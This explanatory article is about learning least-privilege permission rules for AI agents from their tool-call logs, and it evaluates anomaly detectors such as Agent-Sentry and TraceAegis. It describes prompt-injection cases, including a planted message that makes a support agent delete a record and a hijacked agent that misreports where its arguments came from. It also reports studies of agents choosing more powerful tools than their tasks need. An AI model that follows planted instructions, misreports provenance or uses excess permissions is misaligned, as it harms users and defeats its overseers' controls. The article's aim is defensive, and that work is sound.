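# Learning least-privilege permission rules for AI agents from their logs

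## Permissions, logs and the least an agent needs

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out a task for a person by operating other programs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a model that calls tools repeatedly in a loop. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the model requests a tool and uses the result to choose its next request. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants an agent to find recent emails about an event, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent would search the mailbox, open some messages and write to the disk. Each request for a tool is a tool call, with a tool name and arguments such as the search terms or the file name. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from the prompt to the final answer.

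An agent's tool call can succeed only if the agent has permission for it, meaning the right to perform a given action on a given resource. The policy is the set of rules that determines which tool calls go through, which ones the software refuses and which ones wait for a person. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access and contrasted permission to read with permission to write. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, write each permission as a pair of one operation and one resource.

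The 1975 paper also stated the principle of least privilege, that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reprinted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, 2005). Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that the principle limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it minimizes interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper use of a privilege less likely.

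Agents often hold far more permissions than they need. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in repositories. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. It needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues of one repository. An attacker can exploit the surplus through prompt injection, which means planting malicious instructions in text the agent reads. The paper mentions a report of one such instruction in a public repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The paper also cites two figures on surplus permissions, though neither measures AI agents. Identities in one vendor's study of cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub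 workflows held more than they needed.

One way to find permissions an agent doesn't need is to check which ones it has used. Most systems can log an agent's tool calls, and software can compare that log with the agent's permissions and propose a smaller set. Computing access rules from records of past access is called policy mining. A proposed rule is called a candidate rule until a person approves it, and the period of logged activity it is based on is called the observation period.

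### An invented example: the support agent

In a hypothetical example, a company runs an agent that handles customer-support tickets. Over 30 days of observation, the agent makes 3,000 runs and uses six of its 40 permissions.

| Permission | Runs that used it | Share of runs | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ticket.read | 3,000 | 100% | |
| customer.read | 2,400 | 80% | |
| ticket.reply | 2,100 | 70% | |
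| refund.create | 240 | 8% | Amounts of $5 to $80 |
| report.export | 1 | 0.03% | A month-end report |
| customer.delete | 1 | 0.03% | After the agent read a message with planted instructions |
| The other 34 | 0 | 0% | |

Each action occurs at most once per run, so the number of runs that used a permission is also the number of calls. The log therefore holds 7,742 calls in all.

Keeping the six permissions and removing the 34 would considerably reduce what the agent can do, but the policy would also allow the attacker's deletion as normal work. A cut-off for rare actions does no better, because report.export and customer.delete have the same count, so a cut-off that removes customer.delete also removes report.export and breaks the month-end report.

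### Granted, used, needed and authorised

The trouble in the example comes from treating four different sets of permissions as one.

| Set | Contents | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Granted (G) | The permissions the agent holds | The current policy and the agent's credentials |
| Used (U) | The permissions it exercised in the observation period | The log |
| Needed (N) | The permissions its work requires | Nowhere ready-made; someone has to judge it from the work |
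| Authorised (A) | The permissions the people responsible want it to exercise | Their decision, which they may never have written down |

Over-permission is G − N, the set of permissions the agent holds but does not need for its work. Under-permission is N − G, the set it needs but lacks. Both definitions depend on N, but the log contains only U.

If the company makes the six used permissions its new policy, the remaining over-permission is U − N and the under-permission is N − U. In the support agent's case, customer.delete may belong to U − N, because its only recorded use was to follow the planted instructions, not to handle the ticket. Permissions in N − U are harder to identify. If the agent needs a permission only for a yearly task, that permission may be among the 34 unused ones, and nothing in a 30-day log distinguishes it from those the agent will never need.

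Even without an attacker, agents use permissions they do not need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models in situations where a less powerful tool was enough for the task. Most still chose a more powerful one at a noticeable rate, although Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Parkinson and colleagues report, for what appears to be the same experiment, that across 544 scenarios six of the eleven agents chose the stronger tool in more than 30% of cases. The rate rose after a tool failed, as many agents switched to broader tools instead of trying another limited one. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of over-privilege under ordinary working conditions, describes how a model asked to act on several targets may use a tool that spans many resources when it could have used a single-target tool several times. The broad tool will then look necessary in the agent's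 log, and a rule copied from that log will continue to allow it.

The distinction between granted and authorised permissions also needs care, because older usage does not make it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines "grant" as "to authorize". With agents the two differ, because an administrator who hands over one broad token grants dozens of permissions without deciding on any of them individually. Michael Scott, chief information security officer at the vendor Immuta, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that an agent may work with legitimate credentials and still do things that nobody authorised. He adds that when a log entry shows that a service account opened sensitive data, a security team cannot tell from it who authorised the access or why the work required it. Need and authorisation can also differ. A company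 might accept that some tickets require deleting a customer's record but allow only its staff to do it.

Research on policy mining has other names for the two kinds of error. *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies* (2013) calls a permission that someone holds inappropriately an over-assignment, and a permission that someone should have but lacks an under-assignment. (Attribute-based access control writes its rules in terms of properties, such as a user's department or a file's type, instead of listing names.) How closely a mined policy should follow its log is less settled. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) describes a well-mined policy as one that covers all the logged access patterns and no others. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) notes that logs give incomplete information about permissions, so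 it lets the generated policy include some that the log does not contain. It also calls these over-assignments, which can mislead readers because the work may need a permission that is not in the log.

*The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019) used some logs that held only 7% of all possible authorisation requests, and concluded that nobody should expect software to deduce every permission from such logs. It presents policy miners as a way to save administrators work, not to replace them. The 2013 and 2014 papers mostly address data that is missing or left over from a former job. An agent's log can also contain recent actions that an attacker caused, which is another reason to keep a person involved.

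### Why an agent is harder to profile than a fixed program

An engineer can restrict an ordinary program without relying on a log. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an Android app, which does a fixed set of jobs. Its developer declares the permissions in advance, and an analyst can read the code to check why the app needs each one. An agent has no such code to read, because in effect it writes a new program for every request.

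An agent's needs also change with the request. If a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, another site for managing code, the agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have access to nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment. A policy learned from many runs has to cover all of them, so it will usually allow more than any single run requires. In the support agent's log, 2,760 of the 3,000 runs created no refund, but a policy that keeps refund.create would let the agent issue one in every run. This excess is an argument for the rival approach, which derives permissions from the task at hand.

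Repeating a request also doesn't establish which permissions an agent needs, because a model picks its words partly at random and the same prompt can lead to different tool calls. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation by running 19 tasks ten times each on each of six models, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

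Yagubyan scored the runs in two ways. Tool-sequence similarity compares the ordered lists of tool names from two runs. It is one minus the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. If one support run calls ticket.read, customer.read and ticket.reply, and another calls only ticket.read and ticket.reply, one deletion separates them and the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Argument consistency is the number of argument values two runs share at the same step, divided by the number of distinct values across both. Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69. Ten runs of one task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 distinct tool sequences, depending on the model.

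Argument consistency fell from 0.72 on well-specified tasks to 0.52 on vague ones, and customers' messages to a support desk are probably closer to the vague end. Variation in arguments had no significant link to whether a run succeeded. However, conditions with high tool-sequence similarity had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the rest.

This is a small experiment by a single author, with simulated tools and older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the exact values may not carry over. The difference between the two scores is still useful to anyone writing rules from a log. Which tools an agent calls is fairly regular, but the arguments vary more from run to run, so a rule that also fixes the arguments will need more evidence or looser limits to avoid refusing legitimate work.

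### From logged actions to rules

Tools that write rules from logs have existed for at least 25 years. SELinux, a security layer for the Linux operating system, blocks any access its policy does not allow and can log the denial. Smith (2001), in *newrules.pl*, wrote an early form of audit2allow, a program that turns those denials into new rules. An example in the *audit2allow* manual produces a single rule that lets programs with the label `myapp_t` open, read and inspect files with the label `etc_t`. The rule applies to every file with that label, including files the program never tried to access. The manual warns against "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes" the tool recommends. Red Hat's *Allowing Access* tells administrators to use audit2allow only if changing a label or an existing policy switch has not solved the problem. MacMillan (2006), in *Madison policy generation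 tools*, announced new tools meant to produce more readable policies and help administrators make good security decisions. Cloud providers later built generators that draft permissions from records of account activity.

Anthropic's *Commands*, the command reference for its coding agent Claude Code, lists a similar tool for agents, `/fewer-permission-prompts`. It scans past transcripts for common read-only tool calls and adds them to a list of calls that no longer need a person's approval. Like audit2allow, it loosens the rules, so a mistake lets through an action that previously was blocked or needed approval. Trimming the support agent's 40 permissions tightens the rules, so a mistake can also block useful work.

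To turn logs into enforced rules, the system first records each tool call. Software then flags the actions that should not become rules, groups the remaining runs by the kind of work they did and writes candidate rules for each group. It checks whether the observation period covers enough runs and days to support the rules, and a person approves, edits or rejects each one. An approved rule first runs in shadow mode, where it records what it would refuse but refuses nothing. After that the system enforces it, and people revise it as the agent's work changes.

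## What the log must record

Software that drafts rules from a log can use only the facts in that log. If the log leaves out refund amounts, the software has no basis for proposing a limit on them. The table lists nine useful fields, each with a rule that requires it. The example values describe one refund made by the hypothetical support agent, which is handling tickets for an employee named Dana.

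| Field | Entry for this refund | Rule that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | support-agent | Any rule for this agent alone |
| User identity | Dana | Refunds only in runs for senior staff |
| Request | Ticket T-5512, about a double charge | Refunds only on billing tickets |
| Tool | refund.create | Refunds allowed, deletions refused |
| Arguments | Amount: $42 | A maximum refund |
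| Resource | Account of customer C-208 | Access to some accounts and not others |
| Outcome | Succeeded | A rule that counts only calls that went through |
| Approval | Dana approved the call | Continued approval for calls that people used to check |
| Provenance | The amount came from the payment record | No refund amounts taken from a customer's message |

The arguments often include the resource, but the log needs a separate field for it because some tools don't take it as an argument. For example, report.export might take only a date and write the file to a folder fixed in the tool's settings.

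The provenance field would connect the support agent's one use of customer.delete to the message with planted instructions, but it wouldn't settle whether the deletion was right. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. The survey also distinguishes how a system produced a provenance record from what protects that record against later changes, and it found little reporting of tamper-evident logs. An agent that can edit its own log can influence the rules that software learns from it, so a program outside the agent should write the log.

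### One refund at three levels of detail

One call is too little evidence for a rule, so for the next table we assume that the company logged all 240 refunds, of $5 to $80 each, the same way.

| Fields logged | Entry for this refund | Narrowest workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and outcome | refund.create, succeeded | Allow refunds of any amount to any customer |
| The same, plus arguments and resource | $42 to customer C-208 | Allow refunds of up to $80 to any customer |
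| The same, plus request and provenance | Customer C-208 opened ticket T-5512; the amount came from that customer's payment record | Allow refunds of up to $80, only to the customer who opened the ticket and only for an amount in that customer's payment record |

An attacker's message might tell the agent to refund $5,000 to an account unrelated to the ticket. A policy that names only the tool would allow it. If the log also records arguments, a policy learned from it can refuse the $5,000 but would still allow repeated $80 refunds. The policy could also limit refunds to customers who have received them before, but that would block a new customer with a valid claim. Only the most detailed log supports a rule that compares the refund with the ticket, and the software enforcing that rule needs the same information when the agent calls the tool.

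Many logs hold only the least detailed version by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open logging convention still in development, recommends recording a tool's name but makes its arguments and results optional, because they may contain sensitive information. The model's instructions, inputs and outputs raise the same concern, and the convention suggests that production systems store this content separately, with its own access controls, and put only a reference in the log. A company could do the same with arguments. It could also log only the fact a rule needs, such as whether the refund went to the customer who opened the ticket, but someone would have to know in advance which facts will matter.

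Claude Code's standard record of a completed tool call, for example, includes the tool's name, whether the call succeeded and where the permission decision came from, according to Anthropic. The log includes arguments only if someone turns them on, and even then Claude Code truncates values longer than 512 characters and limits the whole set to about 4,000. Nobody can base a rule on what the missing part of a long shell command did. Claude Code also gives each user prompt an identifier and attaches it to the events that follow, so an administrator can reconstruct a run even when the log omits the prompt's text.

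The approval field has to show how each call was approved. In Claude Code, a configuration setting, a script or a user's answer can allow a call. Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork can also record an automatic classifier's verdict. These are different kinds of evidence about what people authorised. If Dana checked all 240 refunds individually, the log supports a rule that requires a person to approve refunds much more strongly than one that allows them without review.

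An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that a separate policy layer, not the model, should make each authorization decision and record it with the policy version, the relevant inputs and any required human approval. The article accepts that an agent that summarises public documents needs less detailed records than one that can move money. That seems a sensible way to limit the loss of privacy, since the agents that need the narrowest rules would still have the fullest logs.

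### From CloudTrail events to an AWS policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, has a policy generator called IAM Access Analyzer. It reads CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests to its services, and drafts a policy for a user or a role. (A role is an identity that a person or program can take on.) AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends the tool for agents' roles as well. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes the procedure, which has five main steps:

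1. An administrator chooses a role, a period of up to 90 days and the CloudTrail log to analyse. The administrator also gives Access Analyzer permission to read that log.
2. Access Analyzer identifies what the role used and writes a policy template. For some services, such as the virtual servers of Amazon EC2, the template lists individual actions. For others, Access Analyzer can only name the service.
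3. The administrator reviews the list and chooses actions for the services that have none.
4. The administrator replaces placeholders in the template with specific resources. If AWS cannot restrict an action to particular resources, the policy has to use a wildcard that covers all of them.
5. The administrator saves the policy, attaches it to the role and removes the old, broader one. AWS adds together the permissions in a role's policies, so leaving the old one in place would cancel the narrowing.

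The administrator therefore supplies much of the detail that makes the final policy narrow. AWS's *Generating a policy based on access activity*, a tutorial on the same tool, gives an example of an edited policy that allows every action in EC2 and in S3, AWS's file storage service, on every resource. It then tells readers to return to CloudTrail, find the specific actions and resources, and reduce the policy further. If an administrator skips that step, an agent that only reads files will also have permission to delete them.

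One documented gap is that Access Analyzer does not identify individual actions from data events, which record operations on the contents of a resource, such as reading a file in S3. Its generated template therefore cannot distinguish an agent that only reads files from one that also overwrites them, even though many agents spend most of their time reading and writing files. An administrator has to find the difference in more detailed records, if the company has kept them.

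CloudTrail also doesn't track `iam:PassRole`, the permission to hand a role to an AWS service so that the service can act with it. Generated policies therefore never include it. For example, an administrator who uses the policy generator in the AWS console needs `iam:PassRole` to hand Access Analyzer the role that reads the log, but a policy generated from that administrator's own activity would omit the permission. A longer observation period would not fix this under-permission, because the log is not designed to record the action.

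The tutorial also mentions that many customers create test accounts with broad permissions and use them to perform a specific set of tasks for a short time. The same approach could suit an agent. A test log would contain no messages from attackers, so the permissions used would probably be closer to those the agent needs, but the test tasks might miss much of what real customers ask for.

### Whether a refused attempt can enter the policy

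AWS says that policy generation reviews all CloudTrail events, including denied actions, but does not say whether a denied action can appear in the template's list of individual actions. For some services, Access Analyzer can identify only the service, not the individual actions. A denied attempt can apparently cause such a service to be named, because Access Analyzer finds these services through "last accessed" data, which AWS says includes all attempts to reach a service, not just successful ones.

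The data covers only services that the role's own policies allow, but refused attempts within those services can still count as use. For example, if an agent is allowed to list files in a storage service but not delete them, an attempted deletion can mark the service as recently used even though AWS refuses it. If the administrator then allows every action in that service, the new policy will permit the deletion that the old one blocked. CloudTrail records whether each call succeeded, so the administrator can check there before adding permissions.

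The log should include refused calls, because they may indicate that the agent lacks a permission it needs. In Claude Code, a refused call produces no tool-result event and appears only in a separate record of decisions. Software that reads only the results will keep refused calls out of the rules it proposes, but it will also overlook signs that the agent needs more permissions.

Some tools respond to a refused request by suggesting a policy change that would allow it. Tenable's *Access Undenied on AWS* does this for CloudTrail events marked "Access Denied", and audit2allow does something similar on Linux. If planted instructions caused the request, the change would give the attacker the access that the policy had refused. In its guidance on agents, AWS says it is a common mistake to expand an agent's permissions after access errors without investigating whether the access was legitimate.

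### Use that does not show need

Even a successful call can be poor evidence that the work required a permission. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, which describes a tool that compares granted permissions with recent use, gives examples of direct and indirect use. A program that calls `roles.list` directly uses the permission `iam.roles.list`. Editing a virtual machine in Google Cloud's web console counts as indirect use of `compute.instances.get`, a permission to read the machine's settings, because the console also displays those settings.

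Whether an agent needs an indirectly used permission depends on how it does the work. An agent that operates the web console through a browser needs the read permission because the page cannot display the settings without it. An agent that sends the same change directly to Google's programming interface may not need it. If a company moves its agent from the browser to the programming interface, permissions learned from the old log may become over-permissions, even though the agent's task is the same. Reviewers could find these more easily if the log recorded which program made each request.

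Google also documents a case of spurious use, in which the log counts a permission that the caller never exercised. `testIamPermissions` lets a caller check which permissions it has on a resource, and Google counts each call as a use of every permission tested. Suppose the support agent ran on Google Cloud and began each run by checking all 40 of its permissions. The usage data would show 40 permissions in use instead of six, and software looking for unused permissions would find nothing to remove.

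To filter out such cases, an administrator needs to know which tool call caused each entry in the cloud provider's log. Claude Code can optionally pass a tracing identifier to the shell commands it starts and to some external tools. A system that records the identifier can link its log entries to the agent's tool call. A reviewer could then see that one request to edit a machine produced several reads, or that 40 apparent uses came from a single check at startup.

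### Acting under a person's or a shared credential

An agent can reach other systems under a person's identity or under its own. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for exchanging access tokens, calls the first arrangement impersonation and the second delegation. Under impersonation, the agent receives some or all of the person's rights and is "indistinguishable" from them to the system it contacts. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can name both the person and the agent acting for them.

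Impersonation can corrupt the evidence for a rule. Suppose the support agent uses Dana's credential, and Dana deletes 20 customer records by hand during the observation period. The log then shows 21 deletions under Dana's name, including the one the attacker caused. That deletion would have been conspicuous on its own, but among the others it looks like part of Dana's routine, so a policy mined from the log would probably let the agent delete records.

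A credential shared by several agents causes a different error. If the support agent uses six permissions and a billing agent uses nine, with three in common, a log that cannot separate the two agents will show 12. A policy mined from that log gives each agent all 12, so the support agent gets six permissions it never used. The company also can't write a narrower rule for either agent, because the systems that check the credential can't tell the agents apart.

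A log can omit the user even when the agent has its own identity. In Claude Tag, which lets people call on Claude in a shared channel, Claude works under the organisation's shared identity. Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the log's user fields to identify who made a request. Such a log cannot support a rule that lets managers, but not trainees, ask the agent for refunds.

AWS's guidance for agents separates four identities: the agent, the role it runs under, the individual call and the user it acts for. It attaches broad limits to the role, single-operation limits to the call's temporary credentials, and user-specific limits to the user's identity. Keeping these identities separate is harder across several companies' systems. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft proposal for a standard, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications offer useful parts but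 no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person across different kinds of token. One system's log may therefore name both Dana and the agent, while the next system's log names only one of them.

A company can avoid much of this by giving each agent its own identity before the observation period begins. If the agent and Dana share a credential for those 30 days and no other record separates their actions, later analysis cannot reliably determine which of them took each action.

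## Flagging actions that should not become rules

Before software writes rules from a log, it should set aside actions that may not warrant one. An anomaly flag marks an action that departs from the recorded pattern. The simplest method is to flag rare actions, but the support agent used report.export and customer.delete once each, so frequency can't distinguish them. Frequency also misses an attacker who uses a common tool. If a planted message causes the agent to issue an $80 refund, the log shows one more refund among hundreds.

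Two other signals use more of the log: the order of the agent's calls and provenance (the record of where each argument came from).

### Unusual sequences

Suppose the support agent normally reads the ticket, then the customer's record, then creates a refund. A refund in a run where the agent never opened the customer's record would stand out, even though the agent uses refund.create every day.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns the order of tool calls from normal runs. It arranges tools in levels according to which calls lead to which, and allows tools on the same level to be called in any order. It then splits each run into short sequences of calls and uses a language model to summarise the conditions under which each sequence occurs. For a clinic's agent, one condition might be that knee or arm pain leads to a referral to orthopaedics. The detector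 checks whether the sequences in a new run have occurred before and, if so, whether their conditions hold. The second check can catch an agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even when the sequence of calls is familiar.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on simulated clinic and procurement agents, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, the detector caught 289 of the clinic's 300 abnormal runs, compared with 233 for the same model on its own. It caught 132 of 140 altered sequences in an exercise where staff at a technology company attacked one of the company's own agents. In one attack, instructions hidden in a configuration file led the agent to write its report before the verification step that should have come first. The 132-of-140 result does not measure how often the detector would flag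 normal runs.

The order of actions doesn't settle the support agent's case, because any sequence that contains report.export or customer.delete is new. A suspicious-looking order can also be routine. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a single rule that treats a session as an attack if the agent recalls a stored fact before it sends an email. The rule flagged 1,879 of 1,919 successful attacks and only 40 of 601 sessions without a leak, but those 601 sessions also contained planted content, which the agent had resisted. The rule could not separate attacks from genuinely benign sessions, presumably because people often want an agent to look something up before it writes an email.

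Some unusual sequences occur without an attacker, because the agent is performing badly. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) learned from recorded runs which steps normally follow which, and used departures from that pattern to predict when a coding agent would fail its task. *TrajAD* (2026) looks for endless loops, redundant steps and invented tool parameters. If an agent used a permission only while stuck in a loop, that use is weak evidence that its work requires the permission.

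### How Agent-Sentry traces arguments

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) combines order and provenance to allow or block an agent's actions while the agent works. Unlike Progent and CaMeL, the two systems it was compared with, it learns its limits from earlier runs. The team tested it by replaying recorded runs, so software could apply the same checks to a finished log.

Agent-Sentry first divides tools into those that retrieve data and those that take action, and judges only the actions. It treats a retrieval tool as untrusted if outsiders can write the data it returns. For the support agent, ticket.read would be untrusted because customers write the tickets, while customer.read would be trusted if it returns only the company's own records.

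The system then asks the agent to report the source of every argument and whether the agent copied, derived or generated the value. To collect this information, the system adds instructions to the agent's system prompt and extra fields to each tool's inputs, and it removes those fields before the tool runs. The reports form a provenance graph in which the user's request and each tool call are nodes, and an arrow leads from each source to the call that used its value.

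Agent-Sentry uses this graph to compute 17 numbers, or features, for each action. The table shows four of them for the support agent. We assume that Dana's request gave the date of the report, that the planted message named the customer to delete, and that the refund's amount came from the payment record and its customer number from the ticket. We also count customer numbers and amounts as sensitive.

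| Feature | report.export | customer.delete | refund.create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments from untrusted sources | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Share of arguments from the user's request | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Sensitive arguments from untrusted sources | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Arguments that appear word for word in untrusted text | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Provenance distinguishes the report from the deletion, which frequency and order could not do. But it also makes an ordinary refund look a little like the deletion, because legitimate work often uses values that customers or other outsiders supply.

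Sequeira and colleagues argue that an injected action always takes at least one argument from an untrusted source, since that is where the attacker writes. That seems too strong, because a planted message could tell the agent to delete "the customer whose record you have open", and the customer number would then come from the company's own database.

### How Agent-Sentry decides

Of the 17 features, five describe the calls before the action, such as how many retrievals preceded it. Five describe the sources of its arguments, and six concern sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers. The last is the word-for-word match in the table's bottom row. A classifier called XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, turns the features into a probability *p* that the action is malicious:

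- If *p* is below 0.33, Agent-Sentry allows the action.
- If *p* is at least 0.33 but below 0.66, it treats the action as ambiguous.
- If *p* is 0.66 or higher, it blocks the action.

The thresholds divide the scale into thirds. A company using the method could choose others, depending on how much its staff can review.

Sequeira and colleagues also built a rule-based alternative with eleven hand-written detectors. Eight flag departures from benign runs, such as an action that follows one it has never followed before. Three detect reassuring signs, such as a user's request that contains every sensitive value. Single detectors make too many mistakes, so the software searches labelled runs for combinations. It blocks an action that matches only combinations of warnings found exclusively on malicious actions, and allows one that matches only combinations of reassuring signs found exclusively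 on benign actions. It classes an action as ambiguous if its matches conflict or if its warnings were found on both kinds of action.

The rule-based version allows an action when nothing matches. That default may suit an agent that has to keep working, but software that writes rules should not copy it, because the lack of a match doesn't show that the work needs the permission.

With either version, ambiguous actions are checked against an allowlist of tool, argument and value combinations from benign runs. The list covers values that change slowly, such as recipients and account numbers, but not amounts, message texts or web addresses. An action passes if its values are on the list and come from trusted sources.

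A language model judges the remaining actions. It receives the user's request, the proposed action, where its arguments came from, a few earlier calls and short excerpts of the untrusted text. It mainly decides whether a value came from ordinary content or from a passage that gives the agent orders. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the judge should allow a payment to the account on the bill, but block a payment to a different account if a line at the end of the file told the agent to use that account.

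### Results on Agent-Sentry's own benchmark

Sequeira and colleagues tested the system on 5,380 recorded runs from seven agents, which handled work such as banking, travel and online shopping. Of these runs, 3,299 were benign and 2,081 contained a successful attack. They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. They kept all rewordings of a user's task in the same part, so the system never trained on a paraphrase of a test task.

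| | XGBoost | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Benign runs allowed | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Attacks blocked | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| Decisions by the classifier or rules | 96.1% | 54.0% |
| Decisions by the allowlist | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| Decisions by the language-model judge | 3.1% | 31.0% |

The XGBoost version did worst on the GitHub and shopping agents. It allowed 91.8% of benign runs on the GitHub agent. On the shopping agent, it allowed 93.7% of benign runs and blocked 90.3% of attacks. Both agents often take legitimate values from text that outsiders wrote, as the support agent does when it takes customer numbers from tickets.

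With a carefully tuned prompt, the judge alone allowed 98.0% of benign runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, close to the full system's results. With an untuned prompt, it allowed only 82.0% of benign runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks. Sequeira and colleagues limit its role because it is slow and attackers can write text that manipulates it. Speed matters less when software analyses a log overnight, but the excerpts the judge reads would still contain the attacker's text.

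These results depend on labelled attacks. The researchers planted the attacks and knew which action each one was meant to cause, so they could label every action as benign or malicious. A company with one unnoticed deletion in its log has no such labels. To get them, it would have to attack its own agent in a test environment or use labelled examples from elsewhere. The benchmark also paired the same attacks with many different user tasks, so the system had probably trained on many of the attacks it was tested on.

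A second weakness is that the system relies on the agent to report where each value came from. A hijacked agent might claim that a customer number came from Dana's request when it came from the planted message. Agent-Sentry searches the untrusted text for the same value, which catches exact copies but can miss a value the agent has altered. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their checks only reduce this dependence on the agent. Wang and colleagues list the work as an unrefereed preprint. The system allowed fewer benign runs when it had little data or met unfamiliar tasks.

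### Why most flags are false

Attacks made up 38.7% of the benchmark's runs, but they should be far rarer in most companies' logs. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs are malicious and that the XGBoost version performs as it did in the benchmark. It would flag about 10 of the malicious runs (96.8%) and about 360 of the 9,990 benign ones (3.6%), so under 3% of the roughly 370 flags would be for malicious runs.

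The share of flags that are true is called precision. If *a* is the share of runs that are malicious, *t* the share of malicious runs the detector flags and *f* the share of benign runs it flags, then:

precision = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

With *t* at 0.968 and *f* at 0.036, precision depends heavily on how common attacks are.

| Share of runs that are malicious | Precision |
|---|---|
| 38.7%, as in the benchmark | 94% |
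| 2% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 2.6% |

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of such detectors, including those of Agent-Sentry and TraceAegis. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In the paper's own experiments, one detector scored a random attacked run above a random unattacked run about 88% of the time, but at an attack rate of 2% it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The detector's precision also ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless runs resembled attacks.

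The same experiments suggest that a detector trained on public data may not work on a company's own agent. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another, where all of them did about as well as chance. A released monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's goal did much better without training on either benchmark. But with an open model and a 2% attack rate, fewer than one in ten of its alerts would have been correct. The researchers did not test Agent-Sentry, so these results illustrate the risks of this kind of detector but don't measure how well Agent-Sentry would perform.

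For the support agent, a false-alarm rate of 3.6% would produce about 108 false flags in 3,000 runs, or between three and four a day, which a person could manage to check. If the false flags fell at random, refund.create would lose about nine of its 240 runs, which would hardly affect a rule about refunds. However, a single false flag could remove the only evidence for report.export.

False flags are also unlikely to be random. A detector that flags actions using values from tickets may flag most refunds. If the software then ignored every flagged run, it would have few refunds to learn from, and its policy would block normal work.

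### When misbehaviour becomes normal

A detector that learns from past runs needs logs that are reasonably free of attacks. If the attacker's message had caused one deletion a week, the 30-day log would contain about four deletions and one month-end report. A frequency check would then rank the report as more suspicious than the deletions. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes the same problem in network security, where an automated program that behaves quietly and steadily for long enough can start to look statistically normal to a detector.

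TraceAegis could learn to accept an attack from a single bad run. It adds relationships between tools as it reads more runs, but new runs never invalidate the relationships it has already learned. If an attacked run enters the normal set by mistake, the detector learns that run's order of calls and will accept it later unless the check on conditions catches it.

A wrong label would also damage Agent-Sentry. The rule-based version blocks an action with a given combination of warnings only if no action labelled benign has had the same combination, so one attack wrongly labelled as benign can turn a blocking rule into an ambiguous one. It would also add the attacker's values to the allowlist. Sequeira and colleagues counted a run as benign only if nothing the agent could read contained planted instructions. Researchers can ensure this in a benchmark, but a company usually can't ensure it for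 thousands of old tickets.

A company can reduce the problem by learning the normal pattern from test runs whose inputs it controls. It should also repeat the analysis whenever someone confirms an attack, because the earlier analysis may have treated similar runs as normal. Hand-written warnings about known dangers also help, since they don't depend on the log. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which draws on expert interviews about detecting AI systems that escape human control, found that hand-written signatures of known threats have historically worked better than automated anomaly flags. For the support agent, a simple warning could flag every deletion, even if the log contains many.

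### Attacks that resemble ordinary work

Even with a clean baseline, a detector can miss an attack that changes very little. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, compared detectors that used only basic information, such as tool names and response lengths, with detectors that also used the text of arguments and responses. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the basic version scored 0.64 and the fuller one 0.92. The basic version had scored 0.90 when the training and test data shared tasks, apparently because it had learned to recognise the tasks instead of the attacks.

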